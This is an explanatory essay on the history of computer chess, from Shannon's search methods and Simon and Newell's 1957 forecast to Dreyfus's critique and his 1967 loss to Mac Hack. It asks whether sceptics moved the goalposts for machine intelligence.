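# Predictions that machines would never master chess, and what happened to the standard for machine intelligence

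## Why was chess treated as a test of machine intelligence?

Engineers and mathematicians began describing methods for machines to play chess in the late 1940s. In May 1997, Deep Blue, a computer IBM built to play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. During those fifty years, some people predicted a machine champion by a specific date, while others denied that any machine would ever play well. Many on both sides took good chess as a sign of thought. The sceptics have since been accused of changing their standard once a machine had met it. Whether that accusation is fair depends on who set the standard, how they worded it, and how a chess program picks a move.

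### How a program chooses a move

Chess involves no chance, and both players can see the whole position. The possible sequences of moves from a position form a game tree, in which each branch is one move by one player. Programmers call this a ply, because chess players often use "move" for a pair, one by White and one by Black. In principle, a machine could follow every branch to the end of the game, mark each ending as a win, draw or loss, and work backwards to the best first move.

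Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, explained in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) why a machine could not play perfectly by checking every line of play. He counted about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives 10^120. He wrote that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his figures actually give about 10^106 years. The usual modern figures are slightly larger. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts chess at about 35 legal moves per position and 80 plies (moves by one side) per game, which gives about 10^123 lines of play. No plausible gain in computer speed would make it feasible to check them all. Perfect play is possible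 only in positions with very few pieces left. According to Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, tables that cover every position with up to seven pieces take up 140 terabytes.

So a program has to stop early and estimate. The tool for this is an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without searching further. Shannon offered one as an illustration. It compares the two sides feature by feature, multiplies each difference by a weight and adds up the results:

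score = sum, over all features, of weight × (White's count − Black's count)

In Shannon's formula for scoring a chess position, a king is worth 200, a queen 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. The king's value is set at 200 so that checkmate outweighs everything else. Each weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) subtracts 0.5 from a side's score, and each legal move adds 0.1. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, but also has one more isolated pawn and five fewer legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +1, an advantage worth about a pawn. Shannon described the weights for weak pawns and legal moves as rough guesses, and he thought every chess principle behind the formula probably had a counterexample.

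A program that relies on evaluation alone plays badly because it ignores the opponent's reply. Minimax accounts for the reply by assuming that White will choose the move that leads to the highest score and Black the reply that leads to the lowest. Shannon's worked example has three possible moves for White and three replies to each. In the version below, the figures in the last column are his, and the other scores are placeholders to show the procedure.

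| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Score after Black's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| B | +9 | −7 | 0 | −7 |
| C | +3 | −6 | +5 | −6 |

Move B offers the best possible outcome, a gain of nine points, but White gets it only if Black blunders. If Black plays well, B loses seven points. The program finds the minimum of each row and plays the move with the highest minimum, which is A. To search deeper, it alternates between minimum and maximum at each ply, applying the evaluation function only to the positions at the ends of the branches.

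The table also shows how a program can save work without changing its answer. Once the program has scored A at +1 and found that Black's second reply to B leads to −7, it can skip the third reply because B is already worse than A. This shortcut, called alpha-beta search, in the best case cuts the number of positions to roughly the square root of the full count, which lets a program search about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. Regan estimates that with 30 to 40 legal moves per position, such cutoffs reduce the effective number of branches at each ply to about six.

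### Looking at everything, or at a few things

Silver and colleagues describe two ways to shrink a game tree. A program can make the tree shallower by stopping before the end of the game and evaluating the position it has reached, or narrower by examining only some of the possible moves. Every chess program stops early and evaluates, but for decades programmers disagreed about how selective to be about moves.

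Brute-force search examines nearly all legal moves to a certain depth. Shannon called his version a type A strategy and thought poorly of it. Looking three moves ahead for each side, or six plies, would take about a billion evaluations, which is more than 16 minutes per move even at one microsecond per evaluation. Worse, the machine would stop at exactly six plies regardless of the position. If White's queen captured Black's queen on the last ply, the formula would count White as a queen ahead, even though Black was about to recapture.

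Shannon's type B strategy was a plan for selective search, which examines only the moves that rules of thumb mark as promising. The program would follow captures and checks until the position had settled down, and only then evaluate it. It would give high priority to forceful moves, less to defensive ones and little to the rest, and would become more selective as it searched deeper. Shannon's model was human players, who examine few moves. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and in one of these experiments the master considered 16 lines of play and 44 positions in all. Selective search can discard a winning move without examining it, because a winning move sometimes leaves a piece open to capture and so looks like a mistake. Brute force avoids that error within the depth it searches, but spends most of its time on moves that no competent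 player would consider.

Shannon expected a type B program to play "a fairly strong game" at about human speed, but he did not want programmers to copy people. He wrote that a computer was fast and accurate but weak at analysis and recognition, so it should "make more use of brutal calculation than humans". Many people later discounted machine chess because it involved so much calculation, even though Shannon, whose paper founded the subject, had recommended that approach.

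### Measuring strength

Claims that a machine would play "well" or "like a master" need a scale, and chess has an unusually good one. The Elo rating, named after its designer, Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their score against each other. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

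E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

When a player rated 2500 faces one rated 2300, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. The stronger player's expected score is 0.76 per game, or about seven and a half points over ten games. The official table of FIDE (2023), the world chess federation, gives the same expected score.

Results from actual games are close to the formula's figure. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, used more than 7.6 million results from rated tournaments. When the two players' ratings averaged 2400 and White was rated 200 points higher, White won 69.3% of games, drew 17.3% and lost 13.4%. That is a score of 78%, slightly above the formula's figure, as expected given the small advantage of moving first.

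After each game, FIDE updates a player's rating by multiplying the difference between the actual and expected scores by a fixed factor, which is 10 for most players who have ever reached 2400. Such a player who beats someone rated 200 points higher gains 7.6 points, because the expected score was 0.24. Regan gives 2200 as the informal threshold for a master and 2500 as the requirement for the grandmaster title. Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851, and today's programs are rated far above 3000.

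Chess was a convenient test because nobody could argue about whether a machine had won. But a chess rating depends only on results, and two players rated 2500 may choose their moves in completely different ways. The test therefore could not settle whether the machine had been thinking, which was what people most wanted to know.

### Why good chess seemed to require thought

By the time Shannon wrote, machines had already mastered some problems simpler than a full game of chess. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short calculation in binary shows who is winning, and Westinghouse had exhibited a machine that used it to play perfectly. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo had built a device that could force checkmate with king and rook against a lone king. Shannon pointed out that this problem was relatively simple because a person can write out complete rules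 for the ending.

Nobody could write out rules for choosing good moves throughout the game. Masters could say that rooks belong on open files and that an exposed king is a weakness, but they could also name exceptions, and their play looked like judgement. Shannon wrote that a chess program would need something like judgement, along with general principles and a good deal of trial and error. He saw chess as a way into similar problems, such as translation, logical deduction and military decisions. Chess was also practical to work on because it had exact rules and a definite goal, its structure suited digital machines, and it was neither trivial nor impossibly hard.

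He also chose chess because, he wrote, people generally held that playing it skilfully requires thinking. A solution would therefore force them either to grant that a machine might think or to "further restrict" what they meant by the word. He opened a popular article in Scientific American in February 1950 with the same issue, asking whether anyone could design a machine capable of "thinking" and offering chess as the illustration.

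Shannon reported the belief that chess requires thought as a common opinion and did not endorse it himself. He did not say whether he would accept that machines could think or narrow the concept of thinking, and he did not describe narrowing it as cheating. The word "further" implies that people had narrowed the concept before, presumably as earlier machines took over arithmetic and other mental work. He also set a fairly low bar for a "solution", which was skilful play, perhaps at the level of a good human player, and he never mentioned beating the world champion as a condition. By Shannon's standard, the choice therefore came well before 1997.

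Eight years later, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of artificial intelligence research, made a bolder claim while writing their own chess program. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), they called chess the intellectual game par excellence. They argued that it is too complex for either player to understand completely, yet open enough to analysis that each can hope to outthink the other. Anyone who devised a successful chess machine, they wrote, "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

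Newell, Shaw and Simon went further than Shannon, who had allowed that a machine might play well and that people might still reasonably decline to call it thinking. They expected success to reveal something about the human mind, though they hedged with "would seem", which later quotations tend to omit. Their inference holds only if a machine could not play well without doing something close to what people do. This was a reasonable assumption in 1958. Computers were far too slow for full-width search, and a program that had to select which moves to examine would need some counterpart to a master's sense of which ones are worth considering.

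These three were optimists about machine chess. In 1957 Simon and Newell had forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years. The best-known statement of the idea that chess reaches the core of the intellect therefore came from people who had good reason to value the success they expected, rather than from doubters looking for a test that machines would fail. Sceptics often shared the idea, but they were not alone in setting the standard.

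Moving the goalposts means changing the standard for success after someone has met it. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Klowden and Tao (2026) use chess as their example of this effect in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*. The British mathematician Alan Turing had noticed the psychology behind this by 1948. In a report that *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes, he remarked that playing chess against a machine feels like a contest with "something alive", but that people have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" when they can explain and predict a machine's behaviour.

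The AI effect and moving the goalposts are easy to confuse, but they require different evidence. The AI effect concerns general opinion, so a change in what most people say about chess is enough to show it. Accusing someone of moving the goalposts requires evidence that the same person accepted good chess as proof of intelligence beforehand and rejected it afterwards. If one person said in 1958 that chess reaches the core of the intellect, and another said in 1997 that it is only calculation, the two disagree, but neither may have changed their standard.

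## What did Simon and Newell predict, and why were they wrong about the date?

Simon and Newell made their forecast of a computer champion on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The talk was about how managers solve problems, and chess was one of several examples. Simon spoke for both men, and they published the talk early the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

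### The reasons for expecting a champion by 1967

Simon and Newell based their talk on a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A problem is well-structured if somebody can state it in numbers and solve it by a known method in a reasonable time. Everything else is ill-structured, such as drafting a sick-leave policy or judging how good a school system is. They told their audience that most of an executive's important decisions are closer to the ill-structured end, and that managers still made them by judgement and intuition, according to extracts reprinted on the economics blog Conversable Economist. Chess is also ill-structured by this definition, despite its exact rules, because no known method can find the best move in a reasonable time.

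Simon and Newell reported that researchers had begun to program heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to solve such problems. Intuition, insight and learning no longer belonged to humans alone, they said, because "any large high-speed computer can be programmed to exhibit them also". If so, the computers of 1957 were already big enough, and researchers only had to write the programs.

Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few". He described a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, and the Logic Theorist, which he and Newell had written with Cliff Shaw to find proofs in symbolic logic. One computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer and another played a fair game of checkers. The ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music, and several machines knew "the rudiments of chess". From these developments, and from the speed at which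 research was moving, he drew four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept computers out.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of such programs.

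Anyone could check these forecasts in November 1967. Simon also made a much larger claim without a date, that in "a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds.

### The programs they had to go on

In 1956 a group at Los Alamos produced a program that played legal chess on a 36-square board and beat a beginner. Its method was close to Shannon's type A strategy. Newell and colleagues wrote in their 1958 chess paper that it looked two moves ahead for each side, scored the resulting positions by material and mobility, and chose its move by minimax. Newell and Simon (1964) wrote in *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs* that it considered about a million positions.

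Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 followed in 1957. It played on the full board and used Shannon's selective type B strategy, which greatly reduces the number of lines to examine. Thirty legal moves at each of four plies produce 30^4, or 810,000, lines of play. Newell and Simon list a rule that keeps only the first seven plausible moves, which would leave 7^4, or 2,401, lines over four plies. Bernstein's program played two games that Newell, Shaw and Simon called "passable amateur games", and according to the website History of Information it could defeat an inexperienced opponent. Bernstein and his colleague Michael Roberts were far more cautious than Simon. They wrote in 1958 that "some day – not overnight" there might be machines that improved with experience, and they closed their article without naming a year.

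In 1955 Newell surveyed the mechanisms that a chess program might need and found them so complicated that "it is impossible to predict whether they will work". Newell, Shaw and Simon did not publish a description of their own program, NSS, until 1958, after Simon had given the talk. They wanted it to play as people do, so they designed it to pursue goals, respond to cues on the board and examine few moves. It also used what Simon called satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best.

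The fullest account of how NSS played comes from a critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in a report for the RAND Corporation attacking the claims of AI researchers. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reports that its creators admitted in 1958 that the program was "not yet fully debugged", that it played five or six poor games, and that in October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Simon did not dispute the result when the journalist Doug Stewart asked him decades later how well the program had played. He answered "Not well" and brought up the ten-year-old himself, describing the child as "pretty bright".

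By 1964, three years before the predicted date, the best program was probably one written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Newell and Simon reported that it had sometimes done well against quite good players who gave it a handicap, such as playing without their queen, which it would not get in a world championship.

### Bellman's letter and Berliner's laugh

The mathematician Richard Bellman, who had invented the optimisation method dynamic programming, objected in the same journal within months. He opened his *Letter to the Editor* (1958) with mock advice for anyone hoping to win honour as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." The joke has a serious point, because a single success refutes someone who says that no machine will ever do a thing, while someone who says that a machine will do it can always ask for more time.

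Bellman objected partly to Simon and Newell's vocabulary. In the passage that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, he called it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully stating what those words mean when applied to machines. Simon and Newell's reply, also headed *Letter to the Editor* (1958), summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered each in turn. They wrote that they had not explained the words because they meant exactly what people mean when they apply them to human behaviour. A computer champion in 1967 would not have settled this part of the dispute, because Bellman was asking what the words meant.

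Hans Berliner, who later became world correspondence chess champion and built strong chess programs, objected as a chess player. In a memoir reprinted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he recalled reading about the RAND program and laughing at the forecast, because he "knew too much about chess" and saw nothing like the play that even a master needs. His memory is not reliable on the details. He placed the talk in 1956 and said the forecast rested on articles about NSS, but the main article came out after the talk, so he may have laughed somewhat later than he thought. He still had a good reason to object, which was how far the programs had to go. He did not say that they could never get there, and by 1967 he was thinking of writing one.

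### Where the ten years went wrong

In June 1994, when Kasparov was still unbeaten in a match against a computer, Simon told Stewart (1994), in *OMNI INTERVIEW*, that he had been "off by a factor of four" and that a computer champion would take 40 years, not 10. This second forecast was right to the year. His "alibi", as he called it, was that he had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess that never came.

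Some evidence supports the alibi. Simon cited the pace of research in 1957 as one of the grounds for his prediction, and Newell and Simon noted in 1964 that a quiet period had followed the first burst of programs. Dreyfus disagreed, writing that a great deal of time and energy had gone into the work in those years and that the only improvement was that machines now played badly on a full-sized board. In any case, more programmers would have helped only if they had known what to write and had machines able to run it. Simon and Newell could have made separate mistakes about how much computing was required, about selective search, or about whether human methods were the way to produce a champion.

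The shortage of computing power is the easiest reason to quantify. In their half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata estimated that Deep Blue searched about 18 billion positions in three minutes, the average time for a move. That is about 18,000 times the figure for the Los Alamos program, which played on a smaller board. If computers double in speed every two years, a common rule of thumb, an 18,000-fold increase takes about 28 years, while ten years bring a 32-fold increase. At that rate, no program was going to win the championship by 1967 with a search as large as Deep Blue's.

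Simon and Newell didn't expect to need a much faster computer. They estimated that human players consider no more than about a hundred positions in an analysis lasting up to fifteen minutes, and a computer of the 1950s could easily examine that many. They underestimated the computing required because they trusted selective search to make most of it unnecessary.

Selective search did work for finding forced checkmates. In the early 1960s Simon helped to write a program for this, later called MATER, whose main rule was to try first the moves that leave the opponent the fewest replies. The rule suits the problem because a forced mate depends on leaving the opponent almost no choice, and it also keeps the search tree narrow. In one position from a game between Edward Lasker and George Thomas, the program found a mate eight moves deep after examining only 52 branches. Dreyfus objected that the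 program restricted itself to sequences of continuing checks, and that Simon had misleadingly implied that similar rules would account for master play in the middle game. Dreyfus was right about the middle game, because in an ordinary position there the opponent has dozens of replies and the best move may be a quiet one, so counting replies does not help. Selective search needs a dependable rule for what to ignore, and nobody had one for most positions. Of the three mistakes, this one probably contributed most to the wrong date, since computing power would have mattered much less if the selection had worked.

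The belief in human methods is separate from selective search, because a program can search selectively without choosing its moves as a person does. Simon and Newell hoped to get their rules by studying players, but their own 1964 paper contained evidence that this would be hard. They reported that Adriaan de Groot could not tell strong players from weak ones by counting the positions they examined, but could by showing them a position for a few seconds and asking them to reproduce it. Grandmasters reproduced it perfectly, and weaker players did worse.

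Simon and the psychologist William Chase later ran a version of this experiment with a control. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, a grandmaster put back about 24 or 25 pieces correctly, and a weekend player six or seven. When the pieces were scattered at random, the grandmaster did hardly better than the weekend player. Simon concluded that strong players recognise familiar patterns of pieces and know what to do when they see them. That explains why they need to look at so few moves. Programmers could not copy them because the patterns come from years of play, and players cannot simply recite them.

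Berliner came to think that a program in the human style had been impossible before neural networks, which learn from examples. Simon and Munakata made much the same point in 1997, when they wrote that a machine would have to learn its patterns for itself because "Human programming cannot do the job". This is hard to reconcile with the confidence in 1957 that any large computer could be programmed to show intuition. The research itself was not a mistake. Simon told Stewart that NSS was meant to explore how people play chess, and the memory experiments taught psychologists a good deal about expertise. But Simon had no grounds for thinking that this research would produce a champion in ten years.

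### The other three predictions at the end of 2026

Simon told Stewart that all his predictions except the one about chess had come true within the ten years, apart from a possible quibble about the word "most" in the one about psychology, but the record doesn't fully support this claim.

He named no theorem to support the claim. When Dreyfus looked for one in 1965, he found a reviewer praising a computer's "new" proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which Pappus of Alexandria had known in about AD 300. A much stronger candidate is the Robbins problem, a question in logic and algebra that had puzzled mathematicians for more than 60 years before software at Argonne National Laboratory solved it in 1996. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a 1997 forum post, quotes the laboratory's announcement. A person had posed the problem, so a strict reader could say that the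 computer proved the theorem without discovering it. Even so, the second prediction came true at about the same time as the first, nearly thirty years late. AI systems settled several famous open problems in 2026, which put its fulfillment beyond argument.

For music, Simon relied on the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, composed with the computer at Illinois. He had played records of them to several professional musicians without identifying the music, and they found it aesthetically interesting. "I didn't say it had to be great music," he told Stewart. But in 1957 he had said that critics would accept the music as having considerable aesthetic value, which is a stronger claim than that a few musicians would find it interesting. In the same talk he had mentioned that a competent judge already found the ILLIAC's music "aesthetically interesting", so the prediction as he later remembered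 it was already true when he made it. Computers can now write finished songs on request, but whether critics accept the results as the prediction requires is still a matter of opinion.

The prediction that most psychological theories would become computer programs by 1967 did worst. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies had still run no computer simulations of thought by 1969, even though its co-founder favoured the new approach. In an average week in 1965–66, its computer was in use for 83 hours, 56 of them spent on debugging and maintenance. Simon wrote in 1979 that psychologists' unfamiliarity with computers had slowed the spread of his ideas, in effect admitting that the prediction had not come true on time. The looser idea that thinking is a form of computation spread widely once personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s.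 Computer models are now ordinary tools for studying memory and decisions, but most psychological theories are still verbal or statistical, and as of the end of 2026 the prediction as worded has not come true.

### Did Simon change his own standard?

Simon had little patience with people who changed the standard for machines. He complained to Stewart that when you tell somebody your computer plays pretty good chess, they ask, "But can it do hopscotch?"

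Simon mostly kept to his original standard for chess. He admitted that the date was wrong, and he never suggested that he had only meant beating amateurs or finding checkmates. Kasparov's world title was not at stake when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997, but the forecast made an exception for rules that bar computers, so it is fair to treat it as a forecast about playing strength.

Simon was less settled about what Deep Blue's win meant. According to Gobet's obituary, *Herbert A. Simon* (2001), he was pleased to be vindicated but disappointed that an essentially brute-force approach had won. In their 1997 article, he and Munakata gave an explanation that suited him better, crediting most of Deep Blue's improvement since the previous year to chess knowledge. He held at least part of this view before the win, so he did not devise it entirely afterwards. In 1994 he had told Stewart that even a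 machine examining 50 million positions needed "tremendous selectivity".

Simon's verdict on the four predictions together is harder to defend. In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, emailed him to ask where the chess forecast had appeared. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon gave the reference and called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again in an equivalent position, for the same reasons, and added in brackets, "Some people never seem to learn." Yet by November 1967 none of the four had clearly come true as he had worded it. To count them a success, he had to ignore the ten-year limit and also weaken the wording of the prediction about music.

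Simon relaxed his standard after the machines had missed it, so this is not quite moving the goalposts. The effect on the record is similar, though, because in both cases the person judging the forecast changes the test after seeing the result. When Berliner raised the chess forecast in later years, Simon always answered that science needs such predictions because they galvanise a field towards important goals. That may be a good reason to make a bold forecast, but it would apply equally if no computer had ever beaten a champion.

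## Did Hubert Dreyfus say that computers could not play good chess?

Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of Simon and Newell's forecast, was teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when he attacked it in his 1965 RAND paper. Writers on computer chess often say he declared good computer chess impossible. According to *MacHack Attack*, a post on Chess.com, he asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old. CASTAC, a blog on the anthropology of technology, reports that he believed a computer could not beat any human, "even a child". He wrote neither in the paper. He reported a single game, in which a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960. He later said that he had only been describing the programs of the day, but this understated his argument, because the paper also makes a claim about the limits of digital computers that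 covers chess.

### Noticing and counting

Dreyfus's argument starts from a record, published by Newell and Simon, of a chess player thinking aloud over a position. The player notices that an opposing rook is undefended, then works out how to exploit this by pushing a pawn, driving off the bishop, giving check with the queen and capturing the rook. Dreyfus called the working-out "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it. He was interested in how the player had noticed the rook, which he called "zeroing in".

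Simon thought the player had searched for the weakness unconsciously, using rules of thumb to keep the search short. Dreyfus objected that if the mind could search so quickly and accurately without conscious effort, he saw no reason for it to stop at the rook and switch to slow, deliberate calculation instead of carrying on to the best move. He proposed that a player takes in the whole board at the edge of attention, and that cues from all over it make one area look promising or dangerous. He called this fringe consciousness. It was one of three abilities he thought digital computers lacked, along with telling essential features from accidental ones and tolerating ambiguity.

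This description of players fits Simon's later memory experiments fairly well, since the grandmasters took in a real position at a glance. But explaining how people find good moves doesn't show what a machine needs to find them. Dreyfus knew this and allowed that computers might process the same information in their own way, so he needed a separate argument that they would do it badly.

### Chess among the four areas

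Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas by how far digital computers could take it over. He kept the areas in his 1972 book but renumbered them, so "Area III" refers to different areas in the paper and the book.

| Area | Number in 1965 | Number in 1972 | Games in it | Prospects for digital computers, in Dreyfus's 1965 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | I | I | "Geography", in which each player names a country beginning with the last letter of the previous one | Good |
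| Non-formal | II | IV | Riddles | None ("totally intractable") |
| Simple formal | III | II | Nim and tic-tac-toe; in 1965 also checkers | Good |
| Complex formal | IV | III | Chess and Go | Amenable "to only a small extent" |

Chess and Go have exact rules, but nobody can calculate them out to the end. Dreyfus wrote that they are no different in principle from the simple formal games, but he thought their size makes them a different kind of problem in practice, because programmers can no longer rely on calculation alone. Programmers borrow methods from human players, such as judging a position, but he thought these methods work for people only because people have fringe consciousness and the other two abilities. He called the attempt to treat chess this way "doomed to failure". In his summary, he wrote that "significant developments" in the complex formal and non-formal areas would have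 to await "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing prototype.

That is an impossibility claim, and it covers chess. It applies only to digital computers and does not specify how well a program would have to play to count as a significant development.

### From exponential growth to a loop of definitions

The reasoning behind the claim has three steps, starting with the size of the game tree. In checkers, Dreyfus wrote, a program can explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves", because players must capture when they can and the pieces block one another. In chess the tree grows too fast for this, so a program must prune it by discarding most moves without examining what follows.

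The fiercest reply came from Papert (1968), a mathematician working on AI at MIT. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he objected that the claim about checkers was wrong by an enormous margin. He took seven legal moves as a plausible average for a position in checkers and 30 for one in chess. At seven moves per position, twenty plies of checkers give 7^20, or about 8 × 10^16, lines of play, which would take some 2,500 years to examine at one per microsecond. Papert's own calculation used only five moves per position, and he still found that a game would last centuries. He granted that Dreyfus might have meant only that some forced lines run to twenty moves, but then the same is true of chess. The difference between the games is one of degree. With 30 moves per position, a chess program reaches 8 × 10^16 lines between the eleventh and twelfth ply, so the same amount of searching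 goes a little over half as deep as in checkers, a gap that faster computers can make up.

Pruning also causes mistakes, because any rule that saves time by discarding moves will sometimes discard the winning one. Dreyfus concluded that there would "always be games that people can win and machines cannot". But a machine can still be the better player, since people overlook winning moves too, and over many games the better player is the one who overlooks fewer. Papert called Dreyfus's mistake the superhuman human fallacy, because Dreyfus had compared the machine with a person who never misses anything. Dreyfus's sentence was true even in May 1997, when Kasparov won a game against Deep Blue but lost the match.

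The last step concerns the evaluation function. Suppose a program's score for a position depends on which pieces are in danger. Whether an attacked piece is in danger depends on what defends it, whether capturing it would uncover a check or allow a forced mate, and which side is attacking. Each refinement brings in more of the board, until the programmer has to define something like a forced mate in terms of which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus thought that if the programmer stopped refining, the machine would play crudely, and if the programmer went on, the definitions would become circular and the machine could not play at all. Human players avoid this problem because they make "danger" only as precise as the decision requires.

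Papert answered that programmers define things in terms of themselves all the time. For example, the factorial of a number n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. Each step uses a smaller number, so the process ends when it reaches 0. A chess program can decide whether a piece is in danger in much the same way, by trying captures and recaptures until none are left or it reaches a fixed depth. Shannon had proposed something close to this in 1950. The result is only an approximation, but Dreyfus had no argument that it must be a poor one. He admitted as much when he wrote that it was "not clear" how complete the definitions would have to be for good or even mediocre chess.

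### The passages that point the other way

Dreyfus also qualified his claim that people would always win some games. He immediately added that for a finite formal game like chess "this is only a practical objection", because a machine could in principle calculate the whole tree of possible moves. He contrasted chess with betting on horses. A bettor usually looks at a horse's age, jockey and past performance, but the race may turn on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just fought with the owner, and nobody can list every such fact in advance. In chess, the rules fix everything that could matter. His objection in principle, that the relevant facts are endless, therefore applied to racing and everyday life but not to chess.

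He also asked whether computers could use brute force, relying on their speed and accuracy to "bludgeon through" where people have more elegant techniques. He answered that only experimentation could determine how far faster machines and clever heuristics would get. In a footnote he observed that programs without heuristics had done as well as or better than programs with them wherever anyone had compared the two, in checkers, logic, pattern recognition and chess.

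The evidence for chess was thin. It presumably came from Newell, Shaw and Simon's remark, which Dreyfus quotes, that the Los Alamos program and the two selective programs after it all played about equally badly in about the same computing time. Still, the footnote contains the paper's most useful observation about chess. If selection by rules of thumb had gained programmers nothing, an obvious next step was to select less and calculate more. Dreyfus didn't draw that conclusion in 1965. He still treated selection as unavoidable in chess, so he took its failure as a bad sign for chess programs in general.

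His conclusions are also more confident than the arguments that lead to them. At the end of the second of the paper's three parts, he wrote that the slowdown in research suggested that the boundary "may be near". Twenty pages later, having offered no new evidence about chess programs, he wrote that the difficulties suggested that "the boundary is near", and that to remain optimistic "borders on self-delusion". Readers can honestly disagree about what he said, depending on whether they remember the detailed discussion or the ending.

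### The game against Mac Hack

Most of the trouble came from a sentence in Dreyfus's survey of existing programs. After quoting Newell, Shaw and Simon on their mediocre play, he wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess" and added that the championship was only two years away.

Within about a year Richard Greenblatt, a student at MIT, had a much better program, usually called Mac Hack, running on a PDP-6 computer. In January 1967 it entered a tournament for human amateurs in Boston and scored half a point from five games. A report of the event, reprinted in Chess for All Ages (2017), gives it a provisional rating of 1239 and describes it as a beginner whose play was "extremely erratic", though it managed a couple of pretty combinations. It soon improved. According to ChessBase, during 1967 it beat a player rated 1500 and won a local tournament's prize for Class D (players rated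 1200 to 1399). Its best results included a draw with a player rated 1880.

Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play it that year. *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*, a list of the program's games on Chessgames.com, shows that Dreyfus played White, opened with the Giuoco Piano and lost in 37 moves. His defeat doesn't show much about the program's strength, because he was a weak player. He described himself as a rank amateur. A chess coach who went through the moves in *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* thought even this was generous and called him "simply a beginner". According to CASTAC, Greenblatt also noted that Dreyfus wasn't a particularly good player.

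SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, then printed the game. Papert reports that the newsletter's only comment was Dreyfus's own phrase about amateur chess. Dreyfus replied indignantly that he had been misquoted, because he had stated a fact and made no prediction. Papert pointed out that "no program can" may mean either that no existing program can or that none ever could.

Dreyfus described his sentence correctly. He wrote it in the present tense, in a section on the state of the field, and began it with "still". It was roughly true, although a few pages earlier he had quoted the opinion that Alex Bernstein's program played two "passable amateur games". But Papert had a good answer, which was to ask what Dreyfus was using the claim to show. Dreyfus used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that research had stagnated and that a boundary was near. When a better program appeared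 so soon afterwards, the sentence remained true of 1965 but no longer supported his conclusion.

### Papert's dilemma

Papert then asked whether Greenblatt's program was a "significant development", and argued that either answer would weaken Dreyfus's position. If Dreyfus said no, because the program had not won the world championship and did not think like a person, he was only denying that machines would be superhuman. He then had no grounds for calling researchers deluded, since many of them would be content with ordinary human competence. If he said yes, he would be admitting that he had been wrong about chess, and the method that had misled him there might also mislead him about translation and vision.

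Answering no weakens Dreyfus's position less than Papert thought. Dreyfus had written that he measured failure "solely against the expectations of those working in the field", and in chess Simon and Newell had raised the expectation of a world champion. Mac Hack was far below that level. Even at about 1600, the rating it reached a few years later, it would be expected to score roughly three points in a hundred games against a master rated 2200 under the Elo formula. Dreyfus could therefore call such a program insignificant by Simon and Newell's standard without contradicting himself.

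That answer does not justify the claim about the boundary, though. In 1965 Dreyfus said digital computers were near their limit, with programs that, by his account, could not play amateur chess. If Mac Hack's ratings are roughly right, the version rated 1600 would score about 89% against the version of January 1967, which was already good enough to enter a tournament. To keep saying that the boundary was near, Dreyfus would have had to count all of that improvement as "near", and he never said in his paper how much improvement the word allowed. Papert's most damaging complaint in the memo is that Dreyfus never put a number on anything. He wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation allowed for no number "between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Papert asked whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better, which was the right question for chess and one that Dreyfus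 never raised.

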